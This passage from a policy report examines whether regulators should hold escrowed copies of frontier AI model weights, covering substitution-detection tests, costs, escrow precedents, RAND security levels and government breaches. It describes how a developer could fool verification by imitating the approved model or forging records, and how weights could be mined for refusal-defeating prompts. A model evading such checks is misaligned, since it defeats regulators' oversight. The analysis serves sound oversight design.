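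A request that specifies a seed also stands out if few customers choose their own. The developer should instead record the seed for every answer and disclose it on request after the regulator has collected the answer. But the developer must not be free to supply the hidden prompt afterwards, because it could invent one containing the unapproved model's answer and an instruction to repeat it. The approved model's replay would then match.

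Karvonen and colleagues also propose a faster test in which the provider sends compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. A provider could cheat by writing an answer with one model and then running the approved model over the text to produce the records. This wouldn't save the provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive approved model, but a developer hiding a more dangerous model might willingly pay the extra cost.

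Most of this research assumes that the provider is trying to cut costs, and tests detection methods on open-weight models much smaller than a trillion parameters. A frontier developer would know its own model far better than the tester and could train a modified version to imitate the original on ordinary prompts. The published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a custodian would detect such a substitution.

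### What the copy adds

A regulator may not need the weights to detect crude substitutions. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to simple questions, using only counts of earlier answers. It matched 92 of the 96 endpoints it checked to the advertised model. Of the other four, one had served a substitute, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official services and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers. When the official service itself is in doubt, however, there may be no trusted service to compare it with.

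The regulator could record its own baseline of model answers on the day of the evaluation. Ten thousand answers of 400 tokens each would take up roughly 16 megabytes, at about four bytes per token. These answers would be far safer to store than the weights, and they would support the Gao test. But the regulator couldn't score answers to new prompts. It would have to reuse the recorded prompts, and each use would give the developer a chance to learn them.

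The stored weights remove these limits. A custodian who holds the weights, rather than only a hash, can write new prompts indefinitely, score any answer a member of the public reports, and recalibrate the test when the developer changes its hardware.

An inspector with the hash could still run most of these tests on the developer's own preserved file, using answers collected beforehand from the public service. The developer would see the prompts only after its service had answered them, so it couldn't prepare for that round. The inspector would need new prompts and customer accounts for the next round, but these are easy to create. As long as the developer keeps the file and admits inspectors, a separately held copy mainly adds convenience and the ability to test without warning.

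### Depositing the rest of the system

A developer could remove the filter that blocks requests about pathogens, or give the model a tool for running code on other computers, without changing the weights. The public would then be using a more dangerous system with the approved weights.

To reproduce what users receive, the custodian needs the hidden instructions, the filters and their thresholds, the rules for routing requests, the tool definitions, the sampling settings and the exact serving software. Filters and routers are often models themselves, with their own weights. The developer should deposit all of this on the day of the evaluation and date each later change. The API should also return a version code for the whole configuration, so the custodian knows which deposit to load.

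Some parts of a served system can't be deposited. Web search results change from month to month, and a tool may depend on another company's database. The developer would have to log what these tools returned so that the custodian could feed the same material to the stored model. Such logs contain users' private conversations. A regulator could limit the intrusion by logging only its own test accounts, but it would then have little evidence to examine after a real accident.

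The instructions and software change more often than the weights and take up much less space. A regulator that left the weights with the developer could still copy the instructions and software. These copies would not let a thief run the model, although a stolen filter might help someone evade it.

### Running a trillion-parameter copy

Storing two terabytes is cheap, but running a model requires loading the weights into the memory of AI chips. An NVIDIA H200, one of the chips Karvonen and colleagues used, has 141 gigabytes. A trillion parameters at 16 bits therefore need at least

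2,000 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 14.2,

or 15 chips. In practice, the custodian would use two standard servers with eight chips each, which leaves about 256 gigabytes for working memory. Newer chips hold more, so fewer would be enough. Quantising the copy to 8 bits would halve the requirement, but it would introduce one of the differences that the custodian is trying to detect.

The tests themselves need little computing time. Mei and colleagues used up to about eight chip-minutes to score 200 answers with a 27-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to model size, one audit of a trillion-parameter model, which is about 37 times as large, would take about five chip-hours, or less than 20 minutes on 16 chips. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which would reduce the time but not the memory needed.

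Calibration takes longer. For their Qwen tests, Mei and colleagues generated about 4,000 honest answers under each of up to 19 configurations. At 400 tokens an answer, that comes to

4,000 × 19 × 400 = 30.4 million tokens.

If the two servers together produced 1,000 tokens a second, this would take about eight and a half hours. The custodian would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the weights, and probably after major changes to the serving software.

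The cost depends on the price of chip time, which varies widely. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running 16 chips all year would cost about $420,000. Running them one day a month would cost about $14,000 a year, but the custodian would have to load and remove the weights each time.

Staff would probably cost more than chips. Each developer has its own serving software, which changes often, and the custodian would have to keep a working version of it. A reasonable minimum might be three engineers to maintain the system and two specialists to design tests and investigate failures. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $1.5 million a year. For five developers with no shared staff, the total with year-round chips would be about $9.6 million a year, before guards or secure buildings. That is nearly two thirds of the $15 million budget that Third Way attributes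 to CAISI. Sharing staff between developers would reduce the total, and supervised tests at the developers' own sites would reduce it further, because the developers already have the chips and the engineers who know how to run their models.

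## What happened when regulators held copies of other software

Election officials, gambling regulators and telecoms security agencies need to know whether the software in use matches the tested version. They have tried storing copies, comparing hashes and doing both. Drug regulators face the same problem with pills and require the testing laboratories to keep the samples.

### The federal repository of voting software

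The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems after private laboratories have tested them, comes closest to being a regulator that holds its own reference copies. The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* requires the laboratory to deliver a complete copy of a system's software to the agency's repository before the system can be certified.

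Voting software, unlike model weights, exists as both source code and executable code. The laboratory reviews the source code, but the machine runs the executable, so a manufacturer could show the laboratory one program and install another. The EAC therefore requires a "trusted build", in which the laboratory itself converts the source code into the executable.

The laboratory reviews the source code and records a hash of every module. It then wipes a computer, installs the build tools and hashes the result. After confirming that none of these hashes has changed, it loads the source code, produces the executable and hashes that as well. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the computer. Before testing ends, the laboratory installs the executable on the voting machines under test and records the hash of every voting-system file on each device. These records link the deposited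 copy to the reviewed code and the tested machines.

The Election Assistance Commission's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) requires laboratories that test voting systems to verify the deposited build at the end of each round of testing. The deposit includes the source code, the executable, the installation disks, the build instructions and any passwords needed to open the files. The manual calls for detailed instructions because voting systems often have to work for well over a decade. The laboratory also hands over the storage drive from the computer that did the build, or a virtual copy of that computer. The manufacturer and the laboratory both sign a letter, under penalty of law, confirming the build and the deposit.

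The repository cannot show what a county's machines are running, so the manufacturer has to supply an identification tool, such as a disc that starts the machine independently and checks the hashes of its files. Once the laboratory has tested the tool, local officials can use it without seeing the source code. Hashes are therefore enough for routine checks, and the full copy is mainly useful for disputes and updates.

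When a manufacturer changes a certified system, the laboratory can take the original build environment out of storage, confirm its hash and rebuild only the changed files. If the environment is missing or its hash doesn't match, the laboratory has to build a new one. ACCURATE's *Public Comment*, from a group of academic researchers on voting security, had asked for clearer rules on this situation and for reports of election failures to feed back into certification testing. A repository helps with the second request only if somebody uses the stored copy to investigate the failures.

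The repository's independence also depends on the agency that runs it. Congress gave the EAC four commissioners and allowed no more than two from the same party. In July 2026, President Trump removed both Democrats, and the only remaining Republican resigned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* (2026). The commission had earlier declined to require proof of citizenship for voter registration, though the White House gave no specific reason for the removals. The White House relied on a Supreme Court ruling from the previous month that made it easier for presidents to dismiss members of independent agencies, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

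Neither outlet reported any interference with the stored software, and the agency certified another voting system in September. But lawmakers who placed weights with an independent American agency could no longer assume that its leaders would keep their jobs if they resisted a president. This strengthens the case for having a court apply the release conditions.

### The hashes at NIST

NIST runs a separate collection, the National Software Reference Library, which records the hashes of known software files. In June 2004, the EAC's chairman, DeForest Soaries, asked every vendor of voting software to submit its code. One company, VoteHere, sent the library the source code for a ballot-security module, according to Route Fifty's *Voting software company submits code to NIST* (2004). By mid-July, two vendors had contacted NIST about Soaries's request and were still settling the legal terms, according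 to NIST's *Report to the Election Assistance Commission* (2004). Five weeks is too short to judge a voluntary scheme, but the EAC later made a deposit in an approved repository a condition of certification.

NIST publishes the hashes so that states and laboratories can check whether anyone has modified a voting system's files, but it doesn't distribute the files. Under NIST's test requirements, the library, or another repository that a state has chosen, must keep the original storage media until the EAC says they can be archived. NIST also planned from the beginning to treat the software as potential evidence in a court case.

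The library is therefore a hash registry that also keeps full copies of the software. If a vendor claimed that NIST had recorded the wrong hash, an expert could recalculate it from the stored media. A registry that kept only hashes would need the vendor's copy to settle the dispute, unless the vendor had countersigned the hash.

Hashes also work only for the parts of a system that are supposed to stay the same. The 2004 report describes checking the "known static sections of files" while a machine is in use. Ballot layouts change with every election, so officials need other controls for them. The instructions and filters around a language model pose the same problem.

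### California's private custodians

California requires the source code for voting systems to be kept in escrow, but the state does not hold the copies itself. Under the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, no county may use a voting system until the system's source code is in an approved escrow facility. A private company runs the facility, and a county cannot store the code for its own system. The company and the vendor may not have a financial interest in each other. The Secretary of State certifies the company and can inspect the facility without notice.

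The regulations require the building to be in California, with a temperature between 60 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit and humidity between 35 and 45 percent. The escrow company does not have to verify what the vendor has deposited, so it could store the wrong program for years, although the Secretary of State may audit it for cause.

Section 19212 of the state's Elections Code, as amended in 2025 and reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 19212*, reduces that risk. The testing agency must send an exact copy of the approved source code directly to the escrow facility within ten business days of certification, so the vendor has no chance to replace the file on the way. The deposit must also include instructions that would let a neutral third party produce code identical to the code on the machines. For systems that only mark ballots, the statute requires a deposit but doesn't require it to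 come directly from the testing agency.

The statute gives the Secretary of State reasonable access to the deposit for several purposes, including checking that a machine's software matches the approved version. The regulations are narrower, allowing access by court order, when a facility fails to meet its duties, or for an audit of the contents. If a county demands the code, the vendor can send the escrow company a sworn objection that the conditions for access have not been met, and the company must then keep the deposit closed.

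Once a county has used the software in an election, nobody may alter the deposited copy. Any change requires a new deposit before the next election, and the old version must be kept for as long as the law requires for other election materials. A similar rule for AI would preserve every version the public had used, which investigators needed in the Grok case.

### Diebold and North Carolina

North Carolina adopted a tougher law after a voting system there lost more than 4,500 ballots in the 2004 election. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems* requires vendors to deposit all software relevant to a system's operation, and a list of the programmers who wrote it, with an independent agent approved by the State Board of Elections. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposited code is the code in use and ensure that this remains true. A willful violation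 of these duties is a felony, as is changing the source code of a working system without telling the board. The board can also impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

North Carolina lets more people examine escrowed voting software than California does. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems*, the state elections board, the state's technology department, the county buying the system and the state chairs of the political parties may examine it. Each can appoint up to three agents, who can't be the vendor's competitors. If the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the software, the escrow agent gives the source code to the county. The board must also review the source code, or have an independent expert review it, before certifying a system.

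Diebold Election Systems, a large manufacturer of voting machines, objected before the first certifications under the law. Its *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Motion to Intervene* explains that its machines used other companies' software, including an operating system and drivers for parts such as screens and card readers. Diebold said it had no access to that code and could not deposit it. In October 2005 the board told vendors to deposit all available software and explain what was missing. Diebold thought this instruction contradicted the statute, under which an incomplete deposit might be a crime. It sued on 4 November to clarify its duties and got a temporary restraining order the same day.

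The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, entered the case on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a North Carolina voter. The judge dismissed Diebold's suit later that month. According to EFF's *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws*, he told the company that if it kept bidding, it had to follow the law or face liability.

On 1 December, the board certified Diebold and two other vendors anyway. EFF sued the board, alleging that it had neither obtained nor reviewed the vendors' code. The court denied EFF's motion, but Diebold still had to account for all its software by 22 December. Diebold said that was impossible and withdrew, leaving only one vendor cleared to sell machines in the state (Robertson, 2005, *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*).

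EFF and Diebold were opponents in court, so neither gives a neutral account. They agree that Diebold couldn't deposit everything, but whether its competitors could is less clear. According to Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*, a Diebold spokesman claimed that the state had found no vendor able to comply. Sequoia, another certified vendor, said it was still trying to comply. EFF reported that the remaining vendor, Election Systems & Software, had promised to meet the requirements.

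The law drove a major supplier out of the state, but the regulator had been willing to certify machines without the code. A statute for AI models could prevent this by giving approval no legal effect until the custodian confirmed that it had received the file and checked its hash.

An escrow law for frontier models would also need a more realistic definition of a complete deposit. California's statute covers third-party software only if it is "available and able to be disclosed" by the applicant. A frontier developer normally controls its own weights and can deposit them, but the system that serves the model may use software from chip makers and cloud companies. A workable law could require the weights without exception, plus a list of any components the developer couldn't deposit, so that the custodian would know before an accident what it would need to get from others.

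### The inspector who cheated the slot machines

Gambling regulators focus on checking machines where people use them. In Nevada, casinos may use a game only after the state has approved its program. Inspectors can later visit a casino, read the program from a machine's memory, and compare its hash (usually called a signature in the industry) with the approved version's.

GLI-11, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, requires slot machines to allow an outside device to check the integrity of their software. The inspector can then calculate the software's hash without relying on the machine's report, since a tampered program could display the expected hash. Hardware attestation is meant to give AI regulators a similar check.

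Outside checks still depend on the people who carry them out. Ron Harris, a computer specialist at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, examined gambling software for flaws in the early 1990s. He used his access to source code to rig some slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. By some accounts, he used the board's own inspection equipment to install the altered program. Accomplices collected the winnings.

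Harris later turned to keno, a lottery-like game in which players try to guess which numbers a machine will draw. He understood the program that generated the numbers well enough to predict them, so he didn't have to alter anything. In January 1995, an accomplice won $100,000 at an Atlantic City casino, and the unusual win made staff suspicious. The investigation led to Harris, who was sentenced to seven years in prison and served about two.

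The keno fraud is the more worrying precedent for AI. A hash check would not have exposed it, because the casino was running the approved program. Similarly, an official with access to a model's weights could study them to find prompts that reliably defeat its refusals, then sell those prompts without copying the weights or changing the publicly deployed model. Rules against removing weights from a building would not be enough to prevent this.

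The slot-machine fraud has a simpler remedy. Officials who study the stored copy should not also certify that the live system matches it, and a second person should check the inspection equipment against an independent hash. A custodian should also record every test its staff run on a model. Harris's case shows that a regulator's employee can abuse this kind of access, but a single case cannot show how often that happens.

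### Huawei's source code in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, supplied equipment to several of Britain's phone networks. From 2010, security-cleared staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined the company's products, including their source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. An oversight board led by the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported each year on the centre's work.

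HCSEC had the source code, but the phone networks ran binaries (executable files). To check that the two matched, the staff had to convert the source code into a binary and compare it with the one in the networks. This works only if the conversion produces exactly the same file every time. Ordinary software tools often produce different files, for example because they insert the current date.

The NCSC wanted HCSEC to be able to make this comparison for every product version used in Britain, according to a passage Commsrisk quotes from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre oversight board* (2018). The report was the fourth in an annual series, so HCSEC still could not do this after several years of supervised access to the code. The board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had sufficiently reduced the national security risks from Huawei's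 involvement.

Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that Huawei also lacked sufficient control over some security-critical components made by other companies, and that some of this software would lose long-term support in 2020. Diebold had a similar problem, but Huawei was already using the components in a live phone network.

HCSEC found faults in how Huawei built four products and worked with the company to correct them. Huawei had fixed one of the four but not deployed the corrected version, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Huawei's involvement in UK networks cause for long term increased risk*. The board expected the work to be finished by mid-2020. Until then, it could not fully trace the code HCSEC had examined to the executables in British networks.

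The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) still could not confirm the match. It found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. A failed comparison was weak evidence of sabotage because poor engineering could produce the same result.

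The government eventually settled the question by other means. In July 2020, after new American sanctions had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, it decided that phone companies would have to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) came out later than usual, partly because of the work needed to analyse the sanctions.

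This precedent should seriously worry supporters of reference copies, though it applies only partly to weights. Source code has to be converted before it can run, whereas a chip can load the numbers in a weights file directly. If the developer serves the deposited file unchanged, an inspector with access to the developer's servers can compare the hashes of the two copies without rebuilding anything.

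But quantised weights have been through a conversion too, and if it isn't repeatable, an AI regulator with the original file could be in HCSEC's position. The regulator should therefore ask the developer to demonstrate the conversion before approval. HCSEC was trying to correct Huawei's process after the equipment was in use, when refusing it would have been much more disruptive.

### Drug samples that the FDA does not keep

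In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some American makers of generic drugs had cheated on equivalence tests, which measure whether the body absorbs a generic in the same way as the brand-name original. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, for example, had substituted the brand-name drug Dyazide for its own product. The laboratory therefore compared Dyazide with itself, and the results appeared to show that the generic was equivalent.

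The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring reserve samples, under rules now in sections 320.38 and 320.63 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The organisation that runs the study must keep samples of both the generic and the original. It must store them away from the testing area, with restricted access, for at least five years after the FDA approves the drug. It must keep enough for the agency to repeat the required quality tests five times. FDA inspectors can collect the samples and compare them with what the company sells.

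A drug company that runs its own study may keep its own samples, but if it hires a contractor, the contractor has to keep them. In 2004 guidance, the FDA warned contractors not to return the samples to the drug company. It also advised the company to send enough of the drug for the contractor to choose at random which units to test and which to hold in reserve. This prevents the company from supplying a special batch for the test and ordinary pills for storage.

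The closest AI equivalent would be an independent evaluator that received the weights, tested them and kept the same file. Regulators could then inspect the evaluator instead of building a central store.

Stored weights are easier to verify than stored pills. When the FDA collects a reserve sample, it relies partly on a written assurance that the sample came from the same supply as the drug used in the study. With weights, an inspector can compare hashes to verify that the stored file is exactly the one the evaluator tested. Evaluators can also run the same weights any number of times, whereas testing uses up pills.

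### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

These precedents divide the work between copies and hashes in different ways:

| Precedent | Who keeps the copy or sample | How officials can check the product in use |
|---|---|---|
| Federal voting systems | The EAC | Compare file hashes on the machine |
| NIST's software library | NIST or a state repository | Compare files with published hashes |
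| California voting systems | A private escrow company | Compare the installed software with the deposit |
| North Carolina voting systems | A private escrow agent | Examine the deposit and rely on the vendor's sworn statement |
| Nevada gambling machines | Not central to the routine check | Read the program and compare its hash |
| Huawei equipment | A centre owned by Huawei and overseen by the government | Rebuild the binary from source and compare |
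| Generic drugs | The organisation that ran the study | Analyse the reserve sample and the drug on sale |

None of the failures described here resulted from a custodian losing its copy. That is only mildly reassuring, because the stored items were much less attractive to thieves than frontier weights would be. Stolen voting software might help a competitor or reveal a weakness, but an attacker would still need to reach the machines. Someone who stole a reserve drug sample would get only a small supply of pills. Stolen weights are dangerous on their own, so a repository that is safe enough for voting software might be completely inadequate for weights.

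The difference in size matters more for inspection than for storage. A county official can check a voting machine with a disc, but even loading a frontier model takes specialised servers.

Voting systems also change far more slowly than AI models. The manufacturer VotingWorks applied for certification of its VxSuite 4.0 system in December 2024 and received it 21 months later (Election Assistance Commission, 2026). DeepSeek made its ten releases in less time. Even a new power cord for a voting machine needed federal approval in June 2026, for 17 versions of its system (Election Assistance Commission, 2026). If AI developers had to wait 21 months for each update, they would either stop improving their models or look for ways around the rule.

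An AI regulator could instead require a hash for every release and a full deposit only for versions that needed a new safety evaluation. For other versions, the developer would have to keep the weights and let inspectors check them. This would resemble the drug rules more than the EAC's repository, except that inspectors could use the hash to check whether the developer had kept the right file.

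## Could a government custodian keep the weights safe?

A deposited copy gives thieves a second place to steal the model, and they need to succeed only once. Even a careful custodian adds some risk, because no site is completely safe from theft. The added risk depends mostly on whether the custodian keeps the copy in a vault or runs it.

### How much risk a second copy adds

Suppose that the developer has a 5% chance each year of losing the weights to a thief and the custodian has a 3% chance. These figures are assumptions, because nobody has published reliable rates. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the copies in a year is

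1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%.

The custodian raises the yearly risk of theft by more than half, which increases the chance of a theft over five years from about 23% to about 34%.

The risks of theft from the developer and from the custodian may not be independent, as with the holders of a divided key. For a single model, overlap slightly reduces the total risk, because a thief who has already robbed the developer gains nothing by robbing the custodian. The total would be 5% if the custodian lost the model only in years when the developer also did, and 8% if they never both lost it in the same year.

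The custodian's security matters most when the developer's own security is good. A custodian with a 3% risk raises an insecure developer's risk only from 30% to 32.1%, but it raises a very secure developer's risk from 0.5% to about 3.5%, a sevenfold increase. A regulator that takes deposits from several companies would therefore have to be as secure as the best of them.

Holding several models in one place also makes it possible to lose them all in a single theft. If five developers each have an independent 5% annual risk of theft, the chance that thieves rob all five in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five deposit copies in one building where a single break-in would expose everything, the chance of all five models being stolen in a year is about 3%.

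The 3% figure is meant for a copy that the custodian keeps loaded on a cluster of AI chips all year. An encrypted copy on drives in a guarded vault, with no network connection, would be much harder to steal. The thief would have to enter the building or recruit somebody who could. Assume that the vault has a yearly risk of 0.1%, and that the custodian loads the model for four weeks of testing a year:

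(3% × 28 ÷ 365) + (0.1% × 337 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.32%.

| What the custodian does | Custodian's yearly risk | Total with a 5% risk at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Holds no copy | 0% | 5% |
| Keeps the copy in a vault | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests it for four weeks a year | 0.32% | 5.3% |
| Keeps it loaded all year | 3% | 7.85% |

Running the model creates most of the danger, as it does with a divided key, so a custodian that wants to compare the escrowed copy with the public service every week has to accept most of the extra risk.

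### RAND's security levels

The usual vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights. Some are routine, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing employees, getting a spy hired, picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and seizing the building by military force. With the specialists' help, RAND estimated how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker and defined a security level (SL) to match each kind.

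| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of RAND's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Two independent layers of security and software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Four layers and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
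| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a custodian that met only SL3 would still be exposed to those eight.

One of the 38 methods is to find an additional, less secure copy. RAND warns that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Its examples include a laptop with records on 17.5 million people, stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and an unencrypted USB stick with Heathrow Airport's security plans that an employee dropped in the street.

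RAND also worries about legal and compliance staff with emergency access to encryption keys, because that access bypasses many other defences. It would forbid alternative ways of retrieving keys at SL5. A developer aiming for SL5 could reasonably object that an escrow scheme creates such an alternative.

A custodian has an easier job than a developer in one respect, because it has no customers and can keep its copy off every network. RAND assumed that commercial models have to be online and highly available, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

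Even when a government custodian runs the model, it can restrict what leaves the cluster. A cluster that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out about four kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware capped output at that rate, a thief would need about 16 years to send out two terabytes of weights, or four years after quantising them to 4 bits. Such limits can't stop somebody from walking out with a drive. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about them. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They should be less of an obstacle at a testing site with a dozen users than at a company with millions of customers.

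In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". By August 2026 it was more optimistic, at least about sites that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility with strictly separated systems and data links that physically work in only one direction. It concludes that builders could use proven technology, and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes.

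A facility designed to keep the weights safe would have few connections, tight limits on physical access and software that rarely changes. A government custodian could accept the first two restrictions more easily than a business could. The third would be a problem, because developers often change the programs that serve their models.

Others expect the work to take longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. The accompanying *Threat Model* describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

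A lower standard is easier to meet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that an organisation should be able to introduce within six to 12 months.

Little public evidence shows which level developers have reached. In July 2026, RAND cautiously guessed that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures it recommends for a related problem, protecting research ideas. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

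A government could improve the security of the weights without taking a copy. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they worked less well without capable leadership, clear requirements, inspections or penalties.

For AI, they expect self-regulation to provide the least security. They expect the most from a law under which a new institute in the Department of Commerce would inspect high-risk developers and test their defences by trying to break in. That law would also cost the industry the most.

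Suppose such supervision cut the developer's yearly risk from 5% to 2%. With a custodian at 3%, the total would be 4.94%, slightly less than the developer's original risk. But supervision without a custodian would leave the total at 2%, so the government shouldn't count better security at the developer as a benefit of holding a copy.

### What thieves have taken from governments

In 2014 and 2015, hackers took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. American officials suspected China. The records included 5.6 million people's fingerprints and questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances describe their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The hackers also took personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

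The attackers got into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with a contractor's login details, which, according to RAND, they are believed to have obtained by deceiving someone. OPM had discovered one intruder in March 2014 and watched it for two months before expelling it, but missed another that had entered in the meantime. The agency's security was poor, but it held these files because its work required them. A regulator could end up holding weights in the same way.

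Agencies with much better security have also lost secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the United States. No one has publicly established how the group got them. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2017, other attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya malware. According to figures cited by RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

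The NSA leak is the closest precedent for the theft of a dangerous model. The agency lost control of a digital weapon, and most of the victims had no connection to it.

Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data from Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years. Some of the data may not have been classified, but 50 terabytes would hold the weights of 25 models with a trillion parameters each.

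Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the Central Intelligence Agency, copied backups of the agency's hacking tools from a closed network in April 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing the material in March 2017. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

The CIA's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a wide range because user activity on the network wasn't monitored. The reviewers acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

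The theft of a model could go unnoticed because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. If the weights then appeared online, the developer and the custodian could each blame the other. They could avoid this dispute by making tiny, harmless changes to the deposited copy in advance, so that investigators could tell which copy had leaked. The regulator would then have to register a separate hash for each copy and check that the changes didn't affect the model's behavior.

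The Chemical Security Assessment Tool, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a closer parallel to a regulator's store, because the law had required companies to supply the information in it. The tool held chemical plants' security plans, assessments of their weaknesses and personal details of workers whom the government had screened for links to terrorism.

In January 2024, intruders got into CISA's chemical-security system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect the same kind of device. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken anything, but warned companies that the intruders might have seen the files. The law that let CISA demand this sensitive material had expired in July 2023, but the agency still held the material six months later. S. 2938 could have the same result because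 it has no rule for weights that remain when its program ends.

In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had gained access to staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been able to read about 150,000 messages since 2023. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly shared less information with the regulator electronically. If an AI regulator suffered a similar breach, developers might be less willing to cooperate with its tests, even if no weights were stolen.

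AI models may make government systems easier to break into. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) cites an Associated Press report in which a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in sensitive government computer systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that, according to the head of the NSA, the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's claim is second-hand, and the official's account didn't establish that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Even the official's more limited account suggests that a custodian should not assume a system is secure because it is classified.

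These cases can't show how often government secrets are stolen, because governments also hold many secrets that nobody is known to have stolen and may have lost others without noticing. Most of the victims were using the information on connected systems, so their losses are stronger evidence against keeping a copy permanently loaded than against storing drives in a vault. The CIA is the exception, because Schulte worked inside its closed network and had the access he needed.

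### The dispute over escrowed encryption keys

The US government has proposed holding other people's digital secrets before. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authorisation listen in. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts. NIST, which now houses CAISI, would hold one part and a Treasury office the other.

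In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the Clipper chip's key escrow system. The chip sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could identify the right key. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prevent forgery, but it had only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate false blocks until one passed the check, then make an encrypted call that investigators couldn't unlock. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and by 1996 the government was promoting schemes in which approved private organisations would hold the keys.

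*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and security specialists, argued that any such scheme creates a way to read messages that is outside the owner's control. An organisation that stores many people's keys becomes an unusually valuable target, and a dishonest employee or one successful attack could expose all of its customers. The government also wanted keys within two hours, day or night, which would leave little time to check whether a request was genuine.

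Escrow of encryption keys prevents people from protecting old messages by destroying the keys. Similarly, a developer can remove one target for thieves by deleting a retired model, but the custodian would still have to guard its copy. Old weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous.

The argument about concentrated risk applies directly to a building that holds every leading developer's weights. The argument about scale is weaker here because the key-recovery plans involved millions of users and constant requests, whereas a weights custodian might hold a few dozen files and open one or two a year. It could keep its copies offline and take days to approve a request, unless it tested them continuously.

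### What nuclear laboratories can offer

Supporters of government custody can reply that developers do not keep weights especially safe either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

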